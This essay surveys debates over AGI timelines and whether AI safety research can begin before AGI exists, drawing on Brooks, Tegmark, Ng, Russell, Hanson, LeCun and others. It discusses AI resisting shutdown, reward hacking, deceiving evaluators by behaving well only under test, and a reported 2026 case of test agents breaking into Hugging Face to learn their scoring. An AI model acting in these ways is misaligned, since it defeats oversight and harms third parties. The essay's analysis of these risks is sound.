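None of the predictions in these scorecards is explicitly about AGI. The closest is that before 2050 no robot will understand its own existence, or that of humans, as a six-year-old understands humans. So Brooks's good marks over eight years show that he judges well how slowly machines spread through the physical world, but they are much weaker evidence about a breakthrough in software.

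In September 2017, Brooks wrote that no program could understand a one-page program as well as a student one month into a first programming class. He used this to show how far AI was from improving itself. By mid-2026, according to Wiblin, the best models often completed programming tasks that would take a professional 12 to 24 hours. Brooks made no forecast about when this would change, but the gap he had offered as a sign of great distance closed in under nine years.

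### What AI could and couldn't do in late 2026

The change is most striking in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down, producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found this solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, according to Live Science in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

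Ordinary office work has proved harder in some ways. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center, but in research the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempts and miss the key findings.

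Brooks's warning against judging machines by what one performance would imply in a person still holds, since a person who could prove the Riemann hypothesis could almost certainly learn to write a decent research report. Tegmark's definition of AGI requires a machine to match people at *any* cognitive task, so Epoch's result means that AGI had not arrived by November 2026. But AGI isn't necessarily far off. Scores of 65% and 82% on professional work are close enough to the standard that a few more years of progress might close the gap, unless the last part is by far the hardest.

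AGI may be far away. Wiblin warns that the programming results come from clearly specified tasks, where a computer can check the answers and train the model on its successes. A task also counts as within a model's reach if the model succeeds half the time, which wouldn't satisfy many employers. But he also notes that agents improved sharply in late 2025 without any visible progress on the obstacles that critics had named, such as the inability to keep learning on the job. Skeptics often identify real gaps in current systems but overestimate how much those gaps will hold the systems back.

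### A dispute about the word

Some people think AGI is already here. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," after the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, as Revell reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

Neither of them gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and researchers have no generally accepted test. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an AI can use a computer. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, it scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on whether the testing software preserved its reasoning between moves. The organization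 behind that benchmark had already warned against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI.

Huang had made a similar claim earlier in the year with a much lower bar. R&D World reports that he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and that he gave 100,000 such agents no chance of building Nvidia. Hardly any of the 2015 skeptics would have called such an agent human-level AI.

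Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, takes the opposite view. In his predictions for 2026, he wrote that AGI wouldn't arrive in 2026 or 2027, and doubted that many people would still publicly disagree. He and Miles Brundage had earlier proposed ten varied tasks, and an AI's success at eight would count as strong evidence of generality. Marcus's forecast covers only those two years, so it is compatible with AGI in 2030.

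Early in 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that researchers first used "AGI" to mean flexible, reliable competence across many environments, and that companies and some academics have since diluted it to mean good benchmark scores or economic usefulness. They have a point, and Epoch's results support it. But they also played down AI's mathematical proofs, partly by arguing that some open problems stay open because few people have tried them. That argument doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of mathematicians had worked on.

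Others say the term "AGI" fits much older systems. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks generality and skill are separate and that the first LLMs were already general, though barely articulate. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the whole internet. Ng made almost the same complaint about machine translation in 2015.

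Brooks and Tegmark also disagree partly over what AGI means. In 2017 Brooks described AGI research as an attempt to build autonomous agents that "operate much like beings in the world." By that standard, a system could outdo every living scientist and still not be AGI, so his date of 2300 and Tegmark's 2055 may not be forecasts of the same thing. Brooks gives no new date for AGI in either of his 2026 updates, though he describes the current excitement about AI as the craziest he has seen in 50 years.

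In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Ng complains that AGI has become "a term of hype" and defines it, nearly as Tegmark does, as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. He proposes a test in which a judge invents several days of remote work, such as training as a call-center operator and then taking calls, and a machine passes if it does as well as a skilled person. Epoch's comparison was a different test, but it suggests the models of late 2026 would often fail Ng's.

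The following month, Ng said that AGI was still decades away, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. His estimate is close to the view Tegmark defended in 2017, when he expected most worried people to guess "at least decades," though it sounds skeptical beside Huang's. The Puerto Rico median of 2055 is 29 years after Ng's interview.

Tegmark wrote that the crux between the two camps was simply that Ng expected AGI later. That difference in timing no longer explains much of the disagreement. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reports that Ng told a US Senate forum in 2023 that AI had about a one in 10 million chance of causing human extinction over a century. Someone who expects AGI within that century can't justify odds that low just by saying AGI is far away. Ng must also be very confident that people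 will keep it under control, or that it couldn't kill everyone if they didn't.

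## Can safety research usefully begin before the technology exists?

Tegmark thought that he and Ng disagreed only about when AGI would arrive, but Ng had also said that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. Someone convinced in 2015 that AGI would arrive in 2040 would have had more reason to worry, but might still not have known what to work on. In the comments under *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI is short for "unfriendly AI") on the forum LessWrong, one reader distinguished the question of whether AGI is imminent from Ng's "short objection, that he doesn't see a fruitful open problem."

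Tegmark wasn't entirely wrong, because Ng said he didn't know what to do about AGI because it was so far off. But the usefulness of early research depends on how closely AGI will resemble the systems people can already study, and knowing when it will arrive wouldn't tell us that. So Tegmark has to show both that nobody knows when AGI will come and that people can do useful work on it before it is built.

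### An open problem

Stuart Russell offered Ng a problem to work on. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he argues that researchers build AI to pursue a fixed objective, and that people can't write down everything they care about. A capable enough machine will pursue what they wrote at the expense of what they left out. It will also resist being switched off, since it can't reach its objective while off. Researchers could therefore start looking for a different way to give machines goals before they know how AGI will work, since they need to know only that somebody will want it to do something.

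Brooks had dismissed this problem in his 2017 essay, arguing that a program clever enough to subvert human society would understand that it was causing trouble for the people who set its goal. Russell replies that the machine might understand this and still have no reason to care, because its goal leaves out the things affected. Russell has the stronger argument, though he shows only that such a machine is possible. Brooks is more persuasive when he criticizes one proposed remedy, mathematical proof that an AI's goals match ours. He says that large teams can't prove a 1,000-line program is safe from hackers, and that people lived with horses for thousands of years without proving any theorems about them.

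Russell also corrected the comparison with Mars. Nobody was trying to send billions of people there, whereas companies were already spending heavily on more capable AI. He suggested imagining a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat. This is a good answer to Ng, since we can know that the passengers will need air before anyone has built the spacecraft. But building a life-support system is much harder than knowing that one is needed, and the skeptics' better arguments are about trying to build it too soon.

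### Waiting for a design

The economist Robin Hanson, who reviewed *Life 3.0* in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, thinks it has usually made sense to wait until problems are concrete before working on them. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to him, quotes his comparison with the year 1500, when people could have done little to work out how to control the weapons and organizations of the 20th century. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Hanson adds that money invested now will pay for far more analysis later, when people know the details. For example, at a real return of 5% a year, $10 million set aside in 2017 would be worth about $26.5 million in 2037. A dollar spent on research in 2017 would therefore have to achieve more than two and a half times as much as a dollar spent in 2037 to be the better use of the money.

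Ord partly agrees, though in his 2014 essay he thought it quite plausible that specific research on a distant risk was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. He also thought that an early hour spent attracting people to the field could produce a hundred hours of later work. He was least sure about research that has to happen in sequence, because the business examples he knew of called for a head start of a couple of years at most, which is a problem for Tegmark's figure of 30 years. On Ord's account, the best reason to start in 2017 was to train people and find out which problems mattered.

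In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson allows that there could be exceptions to the rule of waiting. But according to the summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he thought AI was still too far away even for building up a field of safety research to be useful.

His main exception is "foom," in which a small team's AI improves itself so quickly that within hours or months it outgrows the rest of the world combined. Nobody could then learn from mistakes, so the design would have to be safe from the start. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), he argues that without foom, society has little reason to work on AI risk yet, unless people today want tight control over all future generations. Law, competition and social norms keep firms and governments more or less in check, and he expects them to do the same for AI. He thinks foom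 is unlikely and complains that Tegmark opens his book with a story of this kind but hardly argues for it.

The complaint is fair, but the case for starting early holds even without foom, as long as finding a solution takes longer than the time between first seeing the problem clearly and serious harm. That could happen even if AI improved steadily for 20 years. Russell gives the example of a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. We wouldn't wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody can say in advance how long it will take to find a way to stop it. The example makes his case look a little stronger than it is, since astronomers would know the asteroid's path, and Hanson's point is that we know very little about future AI.

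Brooks made a similar point to Hanson's in 2019. He wrote that if AGI is a long way off, nobody can say anything sensible today about its promises or threats, because the world will have changed so much before it arrives. That is a good reason not to design a control system for the year 2300, but a weaker reason not to study the machines of 2019, which might have turned out to be closely related to AGI.

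Fortune (2023) reported that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared worrying about AI safety now to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Engineers eventually made turbojets extremely reliable, and LeCun expects AI to become safe in the same way, by what he calls "a process of iterative refinement" (quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*).

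The date in LeCun's comparison is a poor choice, since Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930. Some of the knowledge that jet airliners needed was also much older than the jet. In 1954, two Comets, the first type of jet airliner in service, broke up in flight from metal fatigue, which engineers had studied in railway axles a century earlier. That research helped investigators explain the crashes but hadn't prevented them, so the story gives each side some support. When LeCun used the comparison again in TIME's *Yann LeCun* (2023), the editors added a note that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers.

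Tegmark answers in *Life 3.0* that people learned to live with fire by making mistakes and then inventing the fire extinguisher, but that this works only while each accident is small compared with the benefits. This is why society spends more on nuclear reactor safety than on mousetrap safety. Hanson replies that too much precaution has arguably killed nuclear power. They could both be right, because trial and error is a good method if the worst early error is a plane crash but a terrible one if it kills everybody.

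LeCun also weakens his own argument by doing safety research on a machine that doesn't exist. He told TIME that nobody yet has a good design for a superintelligent system, and then explained how to make one safe. His proposal, which may or may not work, is that engineers hard-wire objectives so that the system can't produce any output that violates them. He thinks choosing those objectives will be somewhat like writing laws.

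In June 2023 LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell faced Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, in the Munk Debate in Toronto. The motion, that AI research and development poses an existential threat, gave no date. Earlier that month, according to Fortune, LeCun had conceded that there was "no question" machines would eventually outsmart people. By then he and Tegmark disagreed mainly about whether engineers could correct their mistakes along the way.

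### Waiting for a warning

Brooks expects weaker machines to come first and give people time to adjust. In his 2017 essay, he makes fun of films that add one astonishing robot to a world otherwise just like today's. Long before any machine wants to get rid of us, he writes, there will be less belligerent machines, before those "the really grumpy machines," and before those merely annoying ones.

In 2020 Oren Etzioni, whose survey of AI experts Tegmark's allies had disputed four years earlier, proposed a list of warning signs. He called them canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air. They were AI that can formulate its own learning problems, cars that drive as well as people, AI doctors, and an assistant that can hold a real conversation on a rich topic. When he told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked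 what to do, Alexa replied, "I don't know that one." Once one of these signs appeared, he wrote, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints his article with a rebuttal.

The rebuttal disputes the claim of "ample time." Etzioni chose these signs because they would show that AGI was getting close, so he can't assume that they would also leave plenty of time. Waiting for them is like cutting the budget for disease control until an epidemic has started. One of the signs, conversation, appeared less than three years later, when ChatGPT came out and could talk at length about almost anything. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), recalls that most AI researchers, including himself, had not expected such abilities for decades. He adds that laws, regulators and treaties take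 years to set up, if not decades. This is a firmer basis for a long lead time than Tegmark's guess about research, because governments have a long record of being slow.

Warning signs are still worth having, though they are most useful to people who have already prepared for them. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) proposes asking experts to map which AI milestones lead to which others, which should work better than one person's list. But Ord thinks the uncertainty about AI's timing probably won't be resolved until events are already happening, when only knee-jerk responses will be possible.

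In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead favor resilience, which means preparing society to absorb whatever harm AI does. This includes early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better defenses against cyberattacks, most of which would help however AI develops. They consider it speculative that AI will cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research might settle the matter, as further measurements did for an asteroid that astronomers had briefly given a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. They also expect ordinary caution to catch bad systems. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, they argue, its makers would shut it down and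 redesign it long before anyone let it run something important.

This is the most practical of the skeptical positions, and it hardly supports waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to act before harm occurs and to spend more on studying AI's risks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they admit that governments have done too little of this.

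The robot example is the weak point in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Ordinary caution will catch the robot only if a system that would misbehave with a lot of power also misbehaves with a little. A system that can tell when people are testing it might behave well until the tests are over. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, and they treat this as an engineering problem. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to them, disputes that controlling AI systems will be enough unless the systems' goals are also right. Even if deception is only an engineering problem, engineers need to solve it before anyone relies on the tests.

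### What the early research produced

Ng's objection was partly a prediction that early work would be wasted, which can now be checked against what some of that work produced. One of the 37 grants that Tegmark's institute made in 2015 went to Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, for a small project on human oversight of AI. In 2016 Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and three others wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which describes the dangers in terms of the machine learning of the time. In their main example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or disable its vision if its reward depends on seeing no mess. They called the second kind of failure reward hacking. They also asked how people could supervise a machine when checking everything it does is impractical.

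Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues tried out an answer in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A good backflip is easy to recognize but hard to define with a formula, so they showed a person pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip in each pair was better. A neural network learned to give the clips scores that predicted the person's choices, and the robot then practiced to raise its score. If two clips have scores of *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

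OpenAI later used the same method to train language models to follow instructions, and then to make ChatGPT. Developers still rely on training with human and AI feedback. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that this training has been instrumental in bringing language models to market, but that it is extremely brittle as a defense against people who try to misuse a model.

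The backflip paper is a strong answer to Ng. It appeared in June 2017, the same month as the paper that introduced the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. The researchers didn't know what the important systems of 2022 would look like, yet their method worked on them. However, only about five years passed between the backflip and ChatGPT, far fewer than 30. The method also solves only part of the problem, since it teaches a system to produce what people approve of, and people can approve of things they have misunderstood. By making chatbots pleasant to use, it probably also sped up the commercial race that now worries Tegmark.

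Other early work has been used much less. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, also received a 2015 grant. Its researchers studied idealized reasoners, asking for example how a machine could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. They produced some interesting mathematics, but the companies that train language models have used little of it. At the end of 2020 the institute reported that a newer research program, begun in 2017, had largely failed, and it has since turned to warning the public and governments. Methods for measuring a machine's side effects, such as the cleaning robot breaking a vase, haven't become a standard part of training either.

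This record supports Hanson on one point. According to AI Impacts, he thought that useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs, and the research that lasted did start from the machine learning of its day. He concluded that people should wait, but in 2017 researchers already had concrete systems to experiment on. He also seems to have been wrong about building a field. Ord remembers meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago and not knowing what he meant by "AI governance," which now has hundreds of practitioners. Nobody can say how much of this would have happened without the 2015 grants, and Christiano might well have done the same work anyway.

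### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. This behavior is closely related to the reward hacking that Christiano and his co-authors had described ten years earlier.

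Brooks could fairly cite this as support for his view, since the agents were far from superintelligent and people got a warning well before any machine could take over the world. But he also expected people to adjust as the technology developed. Researchers had known about the general problem for ten years, and one of the leading companies still didn't prevent it. The break-in is also awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect developers to catch dangerous behavior while little is at stake. The behavior appeared during a test, but the agents escaped the test and broke into another company's systems.

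Warnings also help only if the right people hear them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that similar incidents could go unreported unless European regulators interpret the law with its purpose in mind. It gives two other incidents from 2026 as examples of the danger, including a breach of an Australian government health portal.

Tegmark was probably wrong to think that safety research might take 30 years to produce anything usable, but he was right to fear that the work would be unfinished when people needed it.

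### From funding research to seeking a ban

Tegmark no longer relies on research alone. In March 2023 his Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) goes further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists 134,015 signatories.

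In 2017 Tegmark treated the date of AGI as outside anyone's control and wanted researchers to start early enough to finish before it arrived. A ban would instead delay superintelligence until the researchers finished, however long they took. This is a far more drastic precaution. Even a skeptic who is willing to fund some research has little reason to forbid a technology with large benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that limits on who can build powerful AI are very hard to enforce, because the knowledge is already widespread, and would concentrate power in a few hands.

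The ban also depends on the answer to Ng's objection, because it can end only if safety research succeeds before superintelligence exists. If LeCun is right that nobody can make a machine safe before inventing it, scientists could never reach the consensus that the statement requires, and the ban would be permanent.
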